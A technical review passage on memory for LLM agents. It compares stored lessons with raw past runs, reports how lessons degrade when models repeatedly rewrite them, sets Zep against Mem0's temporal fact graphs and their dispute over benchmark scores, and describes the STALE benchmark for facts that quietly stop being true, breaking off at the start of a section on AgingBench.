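The main experiment ran Llama, Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). In each of ten rounds, the agents worked through 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on tasks they hadn't trained on: 134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. They ran the whole experiment with three random seeds. The table shows each model's final success rate, averaged over the three benchmarks.

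| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| ExpeL | 16.7% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 45.0% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Raw runs and stored lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Reflexion | 38.3% | 56.2% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| Raw runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Raw runs and temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

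*More Memory, Worse Agents* found that adding stored lessons to raw runs lowered the overall average from 53.5% to 49.3%. Its title fits that finding but is misleading as a summary of the results as a whole. ReAct, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps nothing between tasks, has the lowest overall average. Even stored lessons alone beat it in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

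That loss also depended on the model. Gemma, which did best without memory, gained slightly from having both runs and lessons. Llama, the weakest, lost about 10 points. On ScienceWorld, Llama with both kinds of memory succeeded in 7.2% of tasks and made barely more than one model call per task, so it probably often stopped almost immediately. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* likewise reports that weak models need to be given less memory.

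Temporary guidance beat raw runs by 6.4 points, but the agent also learned which mode to use, so that comparison changes two things. A separate test isolates the effect of storage. The model wrote guidance for the current task in both versions, but the program saved it for later tasks in only one.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
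| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

On ALFWorld, keeping the guidance eliminated all the benefit of memory for Llama, but made a difference of only about four tasks out of 134 for Qwen. The test shows that storing this guidance did harm, but not that errors reproduced. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote the guidance for one task and the agent retrieved it for others where it didn't fit. Storing lessons written for general use might work better.

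Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, Qwen with stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 reviewed each one first. But the Anti-Persistence agent's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when the selected lessons were permanently added to it. These figures come without error ranges, so the sizes of both changes are uncertain.

Wang and colleagues also report that Anti-Persistence needed the fewest model calls, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for raw runs. The difference is tiny, and the call count does not include prompt length.

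### Lessons that get worse as the model rewrites them

Many systems repeatedly ask a model to merge new experience into its existing lessons, rather than just adding new lessons to a list. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the memory. In much of the study, they supplied correct solutions so that failed runs couldn't be the cause of bad lessons.

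Their most controlled test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. The agent sees pairs of input and output grids and must write a Python function that turns each input into its output. A program generates the puzzles by combining six rules for selecting shapes, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or hollowing them out. Because the researchers know which rule produced each puzzle, they can see when a model has merged lessons that don't belong together.

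GPT-5.4 received a stream of 400 training puzzles with solutions, and the researchers tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same kinds. These are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Memory after 400 puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% ± 3.6 |
| Lessons, with a forced update after each puzzle | 43.2% ± 6.8 |
| Raw solutions in words | 70.4% ± 3.2 |
| Raw solutions as code | 76.6% ± 3.1 |

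The raw solutions roughly doubled the model's accuracy, while the lessons made from them added almost nothing. However, the test favours raw examples, because six selection rules and seven operations make only 42 combinations. A memory of 400 solutions therefore probably contains a close match for most new puzzles.

To find out where the information went, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update. When it could add lessons but not rewrite old ones, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 50.0%. When it could also delete lessons, accuracy was 64.0%. When it could only add lessons and couldn't see the earlier ones, accuracy reached 70.0%. The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging step, but these figures suggest that the influence of old lessons on new ones did more harm. Preventing rewriting raised accuracy by about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons raised it by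 another 20. Hiding them didn't help when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles, perhaps because it then made far fewer updates.

Zhang and colleagues identified three ways in which lessons went wrong:

- The model merged experiences that needed different solutions. Left to manage its own store, it took 71 updates to collect examples of all six kinds of puzzle, but forced consolidation required it to generalise from the start.
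- Lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. On ALFWorld, advice blurred the difference between moving an object and moving an object that the agent must clean first.
- Lessons fitted a narrow set of examples too closely. After many similar puzzles, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single bad lesson can hurt an agent's performance. On WebShop, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and removing that workflow raised its success rate.

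The timing of updates also mattered. On ALFWorld, lessons that the model built up batch by batch did 17 to 38 points worse than lessons it wrote in one pass over the same runs. On the grid puzzles, accuracy was 59.0% when the model updated its lessons after every 32 examples and 43.2% when it updated them after each one. For a developer who wants to keep lessons, it is therefore better to let evidence accumulate before asking a model to generalise.

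### Letting the agent choose what to keep

In another version of the test, the agent could decide at each step whether to keep a raw example, delete one or turn several into a lesson. It quickly filled its store with raw examples and wrote few lessons. Over the 400 training puzzles, it generally solved more than an agent that had to turn all its examples into lessons and lost the originals. When the researchers hid the raw examples, accuracy fell to roughly what it was without memory. Hiding the lessons instead made little difference. The raw examples therefore accounted for most of the benefit, probably because they contained details that the lessons had dropped.

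The evidence that agents choose well is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that agents given a choice were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate, but the table of ten repeated runs shows no consistent advantage. With one puzzle per update, agents given a choice finished at 49.0% and those forced to consolidate at 43.2%. With eight puzzles the figures were 39.8% and 47.8%, and with 32 they were 55.4% and 59.0%.

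In the study's most dramatic result, Zhang and colleagues selected 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had it repeatedly update its lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. Afterwards, it solved only about 54% of them. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results in the paper show that this was its accuracy.) Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the model could have solved some of the 19 by luck and would then have failed a few of them later even without a memory.

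In a follow-up with 33 puzzles, accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten. This is a safer estimate because the researchers had chosen the puzzles for how well the model did without memory, and that choice can't explain a decline between the first and tenth rounds.

Newer models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control of their memory in OpenCode, a coding agent, and tested them on the same kind of puzzle. GLM 5.2 rose from 22% without memory to a peak of 44%, then fell to 22%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40%, then to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and finished at 48%, still better than without memory. GPT-5.5 went from 78% to 80%, then to 68%. Comparing a peak with a final score exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one. With only 50 puzzles,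 the smaller drops could be partly chance, but the 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain that way.

On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6% of tasks without memory, 75.3% with ACE (the best of the three lesson methods in that test) and 91.1% with all the stored runs. The program had shortened each run to a summary before storing it, so the damage done by lesson methods seems to come mainly from merging different runs, and much less from shortening them.

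### When stored lessons are worth keeping

Raw runs take up a lot of space. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 400 puzzles with solutions filled about 250,000 tokens, and the researchers accept that keeping everything isn't a long-term solution. An agent can retrieve only a few runs at a time, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but this works best if it has done a similar task before.

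Lessons can help when no stored run closely matches the new task. Zhao and colleagues took lessons from HotPotQA, adapted them using a few examples from the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, and scored 70% on FEVER. *ReasoningBank* (2025) reports consistent improvements from strategies that a model draws from both successes and failures. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored 74%, while the best version of the stored runs scored 70%.

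The quality of a lesson seems to matter more than whether the agent stores it. This is clearest for skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that curated skills raised their success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points, whereas skills the agents wrote themselves lowered those rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points. However, the agents wrote these skills before attempting the tasks, so the result is stronger evidence about advice written without experience than about lessons from past runs.

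*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar contrast in financial work. Curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, while those the agent wrote for itself raised it to only 0.371, a difference that could be due to chance. The curated skills helped most in portfolio construction and risk management, where they included tested code for the calculations. In fundamental analysis, they raised the score by only 0.054. Some of the benefit of a good skill may therefore come from working code rather than better advice.

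Machine-written skills can work well after further revision. On the SkillsBench tasks, *Skill∞* (2026) reports success rates of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with ordinary self-written skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with skills optimised by its own system. Without the system's self-improvement step, the last figure fell to 55.9%, so the revision seems to have helped. Human-curated skills still did better than the optimised ones in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

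A developer can also screen lessons before storing them. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model, which did not attempt the task, compares the four runs and drafts lessons, stating when each one applies. The first two models then review every draft separately, and the program stores a lesson only if both approve. Once the collection is complete, the program freezes it, which avoids the repeated rewriting that did so much damage on the grid puzzles. Both reviewers can still miss the same error, and their approval doesn't guarantee that a lesson will help on a new task.

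When an agent's stored lessons have become unreliable, warning it about them can recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimiser on an agent whose accuracy had fallen to 47.9%, and raised it to 66.3%. The prompt that the optimiser selected told the model to treat its stored strategies as tentative hints and to ignore them if they conflicted with the examples in front of it.

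## Facts in a graph that records when they were true: Zep

An assistant that serves one person for months needs facts about that person, and those facts change. If the assistant overwrites an old fact, it can't answer questions about the past. If it keeps both versions without dates, it has to guess which one is current.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service that stores facts as links in a graph and records when each fact began and stopped being true. A rival service, Mem0, originally kept a plain list of short facts and had a language model edit it (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). Each company has tested its product against the other's, and they disagree about the results.

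### From a message to a dated link

Zep's graph has three layers. The bottom layer holds the raw messages, which Zep calls episodes. The middle layer holds entities, such as people and companies, and the facts that link them. Each fact points back to the message it came from, so a developer can check the original wording. The top layer groups closely connected entities into communities and stores a summary of each. A new entity joins the community that most of its neighbours belong to. This takes less computation than recalculating every community, but the groups gradually diverge from those a full recalculation would produce, so the program has to rebuild them from time to time.

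When a message arrives, a language model reads it with the four messages before it and lists the entities, starting with the speaker. Zep then searches the graph for each entity by comparing name embeddings and by matching words in names and summaries. A language model checks whether the new entity duplicates any entity found. If it does, Zep merges the two, keeps the more complete name and rewrites the summary.

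The model next extracts facts, each of which relates two different entities, and checks whether the graph already contains them. This check covers only links between the same two entities, so "Nadia likes Lyon" can't absorb "Nadia's father likes Lyon". Each link can carry four times:

- when the fact became true
- when it stopped being true
- when Zep recorded it
- when Zep marked it as no longer valid.

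The first two times record when a fact was true, and the last two when the database treated it as current. A developer can therefore find out both where a user worked in April and what the assistant had on record then, which may explain advice it gave that month.

A language model also compares each new link with related older ones. If two facts contradict each other and overlap in time, Zep always gives priority to the newer information. It records the older fact as ending when the newer one began, and keeps it in the graph. According to Zep's *Mem0 Migration* guide, developers can delete a link or an episode but can't edit a fact directly.

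This rule works better when a fact changes than when a mistake is corrected. If Nadia mistypes her employer's name and corrects it a week later, the graph may show the mistyped name as her actual employer for that week.

### How Zep searches

Zep combines three searches. One compares embeddings, one uses BM25, and the third starts from chosen nodes and follows links outwards for a set number of steps. The third search can start from entities in recent messages, so it can find a fact that shares neither words nor meaning with the question. Zep then reorders the results. It can favour facts that the conversation mentions often or those close to a chosen node, or it can have a model score every result against the question, which takes the most computation.

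In their experiments, Rasmussen and colleagues put the 20 most relevant facts and entity summaries into the prompt, with a date range beside each fact. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time during retrieval, so the model can read dates only on the facts that the search has already picked. This hardly matters for someone who has had two jobs, but if someone has hundreds of similar appointments, the right one may never reach the prompt.

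### A new job in March, mentioned in May

In an invented example, Nadia writes on 12 January, "I work at Orbit." In March she moves to another company, and on 20 May she writes, "I started at Halden in March." In June she asks, "Where did I work in April?"

Zep prompts the model to use a message's date as the start date for any fact stated in the present tense, so the Orbit link starts on 12 January, even if she had worked there for years. The Halden link starts in March, perhaps on 1 March, and Zep ends the Orbit link on the same day. If both links reach the prompt, the model can use their dates to identify Halden as the answer.

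The 2025 version of Mem0 processes messages in pairs. A model reads a running summary of the conversation, ten earlier messages and the new pair, and writes candidate facts. For each candidate, the program finds the ten most similar stored facts, and the model chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. An update replaces the old text only if the new text contains more information.

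The new fact that Nadia works at Halden contradicts the record that she works at Orbit, so Mem0 deletes the Orbit record. As printed, Chhikara and colleagues' algorithm then stops without storing the Halden fact, which they presumably didn't intend. If the program does store it, Mem0 can answer the question about April, but it no longer has a record of where Nadia worked in February.

Mem0's graph variant marks the old link invalid instead of deleting it. Mem0 describes a newer algorithm, current in April 2026, that adds facts without ever overwriting or deleting old ones, so the model has to resolve contradictions when it answers.

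| System | Held after 20 May | Answer for April |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | Orbit, 12 January to 1 March; Halden, from 1 March | Halden |
| Mem0, 2025 | "Started at Halden in March" | Halden |
| Mem0 with graph, 2025 | Link to Orbit, marked invalid; link to Halden | Halden, if the record kept "March" |
| Mem0, 2026 | "Works at Orbit"; "Started at Halden in March" | Halden, if the model reconciles the two |

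The result changes if Nadia writes only "I work at Halden now" on 20 May. Zep starts the Halden link and ends the Orbit link on that day, so it wrongly answers "Orbit" for April. The date is only the day she mentioned the job, but in the prompt it looks the same as a date she stated. The 2025 version of Mem0 has only Halden on record and would probably give the right answer by luck, since it would also answer "Halden" for February.

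### What the benchmarks measure

Rasmussen and colleagues first repeated the test of memory for earlier chat sessions that Packer and colleagues had used for MemGPT. GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.8% with Zep, 94.4% with the whole conversation in its prompt and 93.4% with MemGPT. Rasmussen and colleagues call the test inadequate for evaluating memory systems, partly because the model scores so well with the full conversation alone.

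LoCoMo, from 2024, is harder. In each of its ten conversations, two people talk about their lives over several sessions. A conversation averages about 26,000 tokens and comes with about 200 questions. Single-hop questions need one message, and multi-hop questions need facts from several sessions. Temporal questions are about dates and order, and open-domain questions also need outside knowledge. Both companies leave out a fifth type, which tests whether a system recognises that it can't answer, so 1,540 questions remain. A language model marks each answer right or wrong. LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, as Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* points out, so it can't test the main purpose of Zep's validity times.

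LongMemEval, also from 2024, does test such changes. It has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. In the version that Rasmussen and colleagues used, the chat history averages about 115,000 tokens. The table compares Zep with a full-context baseline.

| Question type | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, Zep | GPT-4o-mini, full context | GPT-4o-mini, Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and order | 45.1% | 62.4% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
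| Facts from several sessions | 44.3% | 57.9% | 40.6% | 47.4% |
| User's preferences | 20.0% | 56.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Facts that changed | 78.2% | 83.3% | 76.9% | 74.4% |
| What the user said | 81.4% | 92.9% | 81.4% | 92.9% |
| What the assistant said | 94.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| All questions | 60.2% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 63.8% |

The improvement of "up to 18.5%" in the paper's abstract is relative and equals 11 percentage points. Zep also cut the prompt from 115,000 to 1,600 tokens and the response time with GPT-4o from 28.9 to 2.6 seconds.

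Scores on questions about dates rose by more than 17 points with both models. On questions about changed facts, which Zep's design should suit best, scores rose 5 points with GPT-4o and fell 2.5 with the smaller model. With 500 questions divided among six types, differences this small probably reflect only a few answers. Zep did clearly worse on questions about what the assistant had said. One likely reason is that a list of suggestions is hard to split into relations between two entities.

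### Does the graph itself help?

These results can't show whether Zep's links and dates helped or whether the models did better only because the prompt was shorter. A fairer test compares two compact memories, one with a graph and one without. Yang and colleagues expect graphs to do well when an answer combines several facts, because the program can follow links from one to the next, whereas embedding search compares each record with the question separately.

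Chhikara and colleagues ran a similar test on LoCoMo, using GPT-4o-mini. Adding a graph to Mem0 raised the overall score from 66.9% to 68.4%. Scores rose by 2.6 points on temporal questions and 2.8 on open-domain ones, but fell by 1.4 on single-hop questions and 4.0 on multi-hop questions, where a graph would be expected to help most.

Three of those four labels are probably wrong. The paper's scores by type average out to its overall scores only if open-domain questions make up about 55% of the set and multi-hop questions about 6%. With those proportions, Mem0's 2026 scores by type would average about 84%, but the company publishes 91.6%. That figure fits if single-hop questions make up the 55%, multi-hop questions 18% and open-domain questions 6%. If the 2026 labels are correct, adding the graph raised scores by 2.8 points on single-hop questions and lowered them by 1.4 on multi-hop and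 4.0 on open-domain questions. With either set of labels, the graph improved scores on questions about dates but not on multi-hop questions.

The full-context baseline scored 72.9%, higher than both versions of Mem0. At this length, the advantages of a memory system are speed and cost. The median response took 9.9 seconds with the full conversation, 1.1 seconds with Mem0's graph and 0.7 seconds with Mem0 without the graph. On LongMemEval's longer histories, Zep was also more accurate than the full-context baseline, but that test used models from 2024, and newer models may make better use of a long prompt.

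A graph also takes storage and time to build. Chhikara and colleagues found that Mem0 stored about 7,000 tokens per conversation, its graph variant about 14,000 and Zep more than 600,000, although each conversation had about 26,000. They attribute Zep's total to the summaries it keeps at every node, which repeat the facts stored on the links. Searches in Zep often failed just after they loaded the conversations and worked better several hours later.

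A competitor made these measurements, but some delay is plausible because one message can require a model to find entities, check them for duplicates, extract facts, compare those with existing facts, assign dates and look for contradictions. Rasmussen and colleagues report how long Zep takes to answer, but not the resources needed to build the graph.

### The dispute over the scores

Chhikara and colleagues measured Zep's score on LoCoMo at 66.0%. The company behind Zep replied that they had set up its product wrongly by assigning both speakers the user role and putting the time in the message text instead of the field that Zep reads. Zep's own run scored 75.1%, a figure that replaced an earlier one the company had miscalculated. The *LoCoMo* page of Hebb Mind, a rival project, lists Zep's original claim as 84%.

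Both companies now publish much higher scores. On LoCoMo, Mem0 reports 92.5% for its own system, and Zep's *Agent memory built for production* claims 94.7%. On LongMemEval, Mem0 compares its own 2026 score of 93.4% with Zep's 71.2%, which dates from January 2025 and used an older model. Mem0 concedes that the conditions weren't identical and that it has no matching full-context baseline. It also lists Zep's baseline as 63.8%, but that was Zep's own score with the smaller model. The 22-point gap is therefore weak evidence about which memory works better.

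Outside checks have mostly cast doubt on the benchmark. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, found that the answer key was wrong for 99 questions, or 6.4% of the total. A perfect system marked strictly against that key would score about 94%, slightly less than Zep claims.

The marking is lenient, though. Chhikara and colleagues told their judge to be "generous" and accept an answer that touches on the same topic, and penfieldlabs reports that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Penfieldlabs also reports that each developer uses its own prompts and sometimes a different model. Hebb Mind, a competitor of Mem0, says it couldn't reproduce Mem0's 91.6% from the published test code. A lead of two or three points on LoCoMo is therefore no reason to choose one product over the other. A developer would learn more by testing both on their own conversations, and also testing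 the full history if it fits in the model's context window.

### Other ways to store and search a graph

Menschikov, Evseev and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalAI*, varied both the graph and the search. A bare link such as "Nadia → left → Orbit" omits her reason for leaving, so their graph can also contain thesis nodes, which each hold one complete thought, and episode nodes, which hold the original passage. Both kinds of node connect to everything they mention. When new information replaces an old link, the program removes that link, whereas Zep would mark it as ended and keep its dates.

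They tested three basic searches and combinations of them. A* looks for the shortest paths between the entities in a question. WaterCircles spreads outwards from each entity and favours facts where the circles meet. Beam search builds a limited number of paths that seem relevant to the question. The first two suit a question such as "How does Nadia know Sam?", which names two people. Beam search seems the better choice for "What does Nadia think of her job?", which may offer only one starting point.

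No configuration was best on all three test sets. Two of these, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, contain general-knowledge questions. The third, DiaASQ, consists of Chinese forum discussions about mobile phones, to which the researchers added dates and contradictory statements. None follows one person's life, so the results are only indirect evidence about personal memory.

All these searches follow a fixed procedure once the question has arrived. Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, argue that the search should change as evidence comes in. They use an example in which the question concerns what Caroline was doing at the time of Nate's video game tournament. No link connects Caroline with the tournament, so following links from it finds nothing about her. Their system, MRAgent, first finds that the tournament was in July and then looks for Caroline in July. Formally,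 an ordinary search chooses its records from the question x alone, while MRAgent chooses each new record v from the question and the set S of records found so far:

v(t) = π(x, S(t − 1)).

Here π is the rule for choosing and t is the step number. Ji and colleagues prove that such a search can do strictly more than an ordinary one, which is unsurprising because it need not use what it has found.

MRAgent's graph connects cues, such as names and keywords, to stored records through tags that briefly describe each connection. The model reads the tags first and opens only the records that seem relevant. Each record can then supply new cues. To answer "Where was I working when Dad stopped taking warfarin?", the system would find the date of the warfarin message and use it to look up Nadia's employer.

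Ji and colleagues report that MRAgent outperforms strong baselines by up to 23% on LoCoMo and LongMemEval while using fewer tokens and less time. However, an early mistake can cause errors in each later step. If MRAgent got the month of the tournament wrong, it could find a true record about Caroline and still give the wrong answer.

### How far one wrong merge spreads

Suppose that Nadia has a brother called Sam and a colleague called Sam, and the program merges them. The brother's node had 8 links and the colleague's had 12. The merged node has 8 × 12 = 96 two-step routes that join a fact about one man to a fact about the other, and 28 + 66 = 94 that join two facts about the same man, so slightly more than half of the routes through it are false. A single false link would do less harm, because between a node with 8 other links and a node with 12 it would create only 20 false two-step routes.

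The merge can also lead Zep to mark true facts as no longer true. If the brother works at a hospital and the colleague at Halden, Zep may treat these facts as contradictory and end the older link. It then rewrites the summary of "Sam" using facts about both men, and the community summary can include the same mixture. In a patient's graph, the same error could combine two relatives' drugs. Failing to merge nodes for the same person tends to hide facts, as with the separate nodes for Nadia's father.

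Mem0's graph variant reuses an existing node if its embedding is similar enough to the new node's. Lowering the similarity threshold causes more wrong merges, while raising it leaves more duplicates. If the embeddings reflected only the names, the two Sams would have identical embeddings and no threshold could separate them. Zep also gives its model the recent messages and existing summaries, which should help if one of them mentions the hospital.

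To undo the merge, a developer would have to assign each of the 20 links to the right Sam, reopen any that Zep had closed, and rewrite the summaries. The original messages make this possible, but Nguyen and colleagues caution that links to the source help with a correction but don't guarantee it.

Neither Zep's nor Mem0's benchmark results include a count of wrong merges, but their dispute over LoCoMo may have tested the effect of one by accident. Zep says its program probably treated the two speakers as one person whose identity changed with every message, because Mem0's researchers had labelled both as the user. Zep scored 66.0% with Mem0's setup and 75.1% with its own. The setups also differed in how they passed on the time of each message, so the confusion of speakers may explain only part of the nine-point gap.

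## Personal facts that have quietly stopped being true: STALE

Zep can end an outdated link when a new message contradicts it, but people often reveal a change without contradicting anything. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that she loves her daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later, she complains that her doctor wants her leg cast on for at least six more weeks. She doesn't mention cycling again, but an assistant that remembers both messages should stop planning her trips by bike.

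Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. Their benchmark, STALE, has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. The best existing model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and most of the memory systems scored below 10%.

### What counts as an implicit conflict

A scenario has to meet two conditions. First, the new message m, combined with general knowledge K, must imply that an old belief v is false:

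m ⊨ₖ ¬v.

Second, the user must not have said outright in a later message that the old fact is no longer true, for example with "I no longer cycle" or "actually, I now take the bus".

In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, which the researchers call propagated conflicts, the new message concerns a different attribute but implies that the old fact is no longer true, as with the leg cast and the bike.

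Some propagated conflicts are debatable. In one example, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The scorpion doesn't rule out the earlier fact in the way that a cast rules out cycling. It suggests that the user has moved, but it would fit a long holiday just as well.

### How the researchers built the scenarios

Language models wrote most of the material. Starting from a list of 104 personal attributes, such as pets, debts and means of commuting, one model wrote an old statement and another wrote a later statement that undermined it. An automatic check rejected pairs that were implausible, did not really conflict or made the conflict too obvious. At least one of the researchers then reviewed each scenario and edited or removed the weak ones.

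The researchers turned each statement into a short chat and placed the two chats among 48 unrelated ones from LongMemEval, for a full history averaging about 152,000 tokens. They filtered out any chat that might confirm the old fact or change it again. They dated the questions so that the new fact would still apply, which in the example means before the cast comes off.

Each scenario has three questions, and the model answers each one separately:

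- **Direct question:** does the user still commute by bike? This tests whether the model can recognise the change when the question points to the outdated fact.
- **False premise:** since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could she take tomorrow? To pass, the model has to object to the premise or take account of the cast.
- **Everyday request:** the user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there. Nothing in the request mentions the bike or the cast, so the model has to bring in the current situation unprompted.

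### What 55.2% means

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for conflicts about the same attribute and then for propagated conflicts. The first four models received the chat history directly, though GPT-4o-mini's version left out some unrelated chats to fit its context window. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
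|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
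| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro's 55.2% is an average of six scores that range from 14% to 92%. Every scenario contains a change designed to be easy to miss, so the score doesn't mean that the model gets almost half of all personal facts wrong. The score also depends on how well a model can find two short chats in a very long history, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't separate this from reasoning about the change.

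STALE has no questions about facts that remained true. The language model judging the answers had instructions to pass an answer to the direct question if the system recognised that the old fact might no longer hold. A system that doubted every memory could therefore do well on that question, even though users would find it very annoying.

Gemini-3.1-pro also wrote the questions, and a smaller Gemini model judged the answers, so the results might favour Gemini-3.1-pro. The judging seems sound, though. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 95.8% of 240 answers from Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-5.4, and the judge accepted only 2 of the 133 answers that the reviewers marked wrong. The judge was too strict on everyday requests, where it rejected about 17% of the answers that the reviewers marked correct.

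### Going along with the question

Gemini-3.1-pro recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but resisted only 30% of the false premises about them. Every other existing model and memory system resisted 5% or fewer in each type of conflict.

To find out why, Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a system that extracts short memories from compressed conversations. Its search found the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but even with that evidence, the model failed 99% of the time. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the model answered that the user had moved, but it gave Seattle advice when asked for resources in the user's Seattle neighbourhood. For the second question, the search ranked the old Seattle record first and the best record about Austin tenth.

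A question that assumes the old fact usually resembles the old record, so embedding search tends to rank that record first. The old record came first for 84.5% of false-premise questions but only 25.5% of everyday requests. Poor ranking can't fully explain why models accept false premises, because models with the history in their prompts had the same problem. They probably treat the premise as an instruction to follow.

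A user who asks for a cycling route may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that the cast came off early. Refusing would then be wrong, but asking about the cast would be useful and should also pass the test.

### Missing the consequences of a change

Propagated conflicts were harder for almost every system. Gemini-3.1-pro scored 23 points lower on them when asked directly and 16 points lower on each of the other two questions.

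When new evidence arrived, LightMem looked up the three most closely related memories. These included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but the model judged that only 3.3% of those outdated memories needed an update. The old and new records then stayed in the store together, and the answer to each later question depended on which one the model followed.

Models that read the history directly may not reconcile the two messages either. In two Qwen models, attention (how strongly a model links one part of a text to another) was weak from the new chat to the old one. The question was linked to both chats, which suggests that if the models compared the old and new information at all, they did so mostly when the question arrived. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns don't establish what caused an answer.

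### CUPMem: revising old facts when new evidence arrives

The researchers' own system, CUPMem, looks for outdated memories as soon as a new chat ends. It files each memory under one of ten areas of life, such as health or transport, and under a narrower slot within it. For the user with the cast, it would work roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts the change and stores it under health and mobility.
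2. The model predicts which other areas the change could affect, such as transport. The program collects old memories from the affected areas, along with a limited number from elsewhere in case the prediction missed something.
3. The model decides whether each old memory still holds, is outdated or has a replacement. Here, cycling is no longer safe to assume, but the user hasn't said how she gets to work now, so the program can mark her current commute as unknown.
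4. When a question arrives, the program checks its assumptions against these decisions. It blocks the request for a cycling route, while keeping the old habit as history.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On everyday requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below the 71% and 55% that Gemini-3.1-pro scored without a memory system. Even with a correct record, the model still has to use it when writing a plan, and a stronger model may be better at that.

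CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. That is less than one cent per chat, although a more capable model would cost more. Higher spending alone doesn't explain the gain, since A-mem, another memory system, cost $0.38 and scored only 5.1%. CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of areas and slots, which may not fit every user. And because STALE has no questions about facts that stayed true, we can't tell from its results how many of those CUPMem wrongly retires.

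An agent could instead record in advance which memories depend on which. *PACMI* (2026) revives truth maintenance, a classical AI technique in which a program tracks the premises behind each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when a premise fails. This should work well for a summary that the agent derived from a message. It seems harder to apply to the cycling example, because no one is likely to record in advance that commuting by bike depends on not having a broken leg.

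### AgingBench: four ways a memory gets worse

STALE tests one change per history. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed agents through 50 to 200 sessions in which facts accumulated and changed. Their benchmark, AgingBench, separates four causes of decline:

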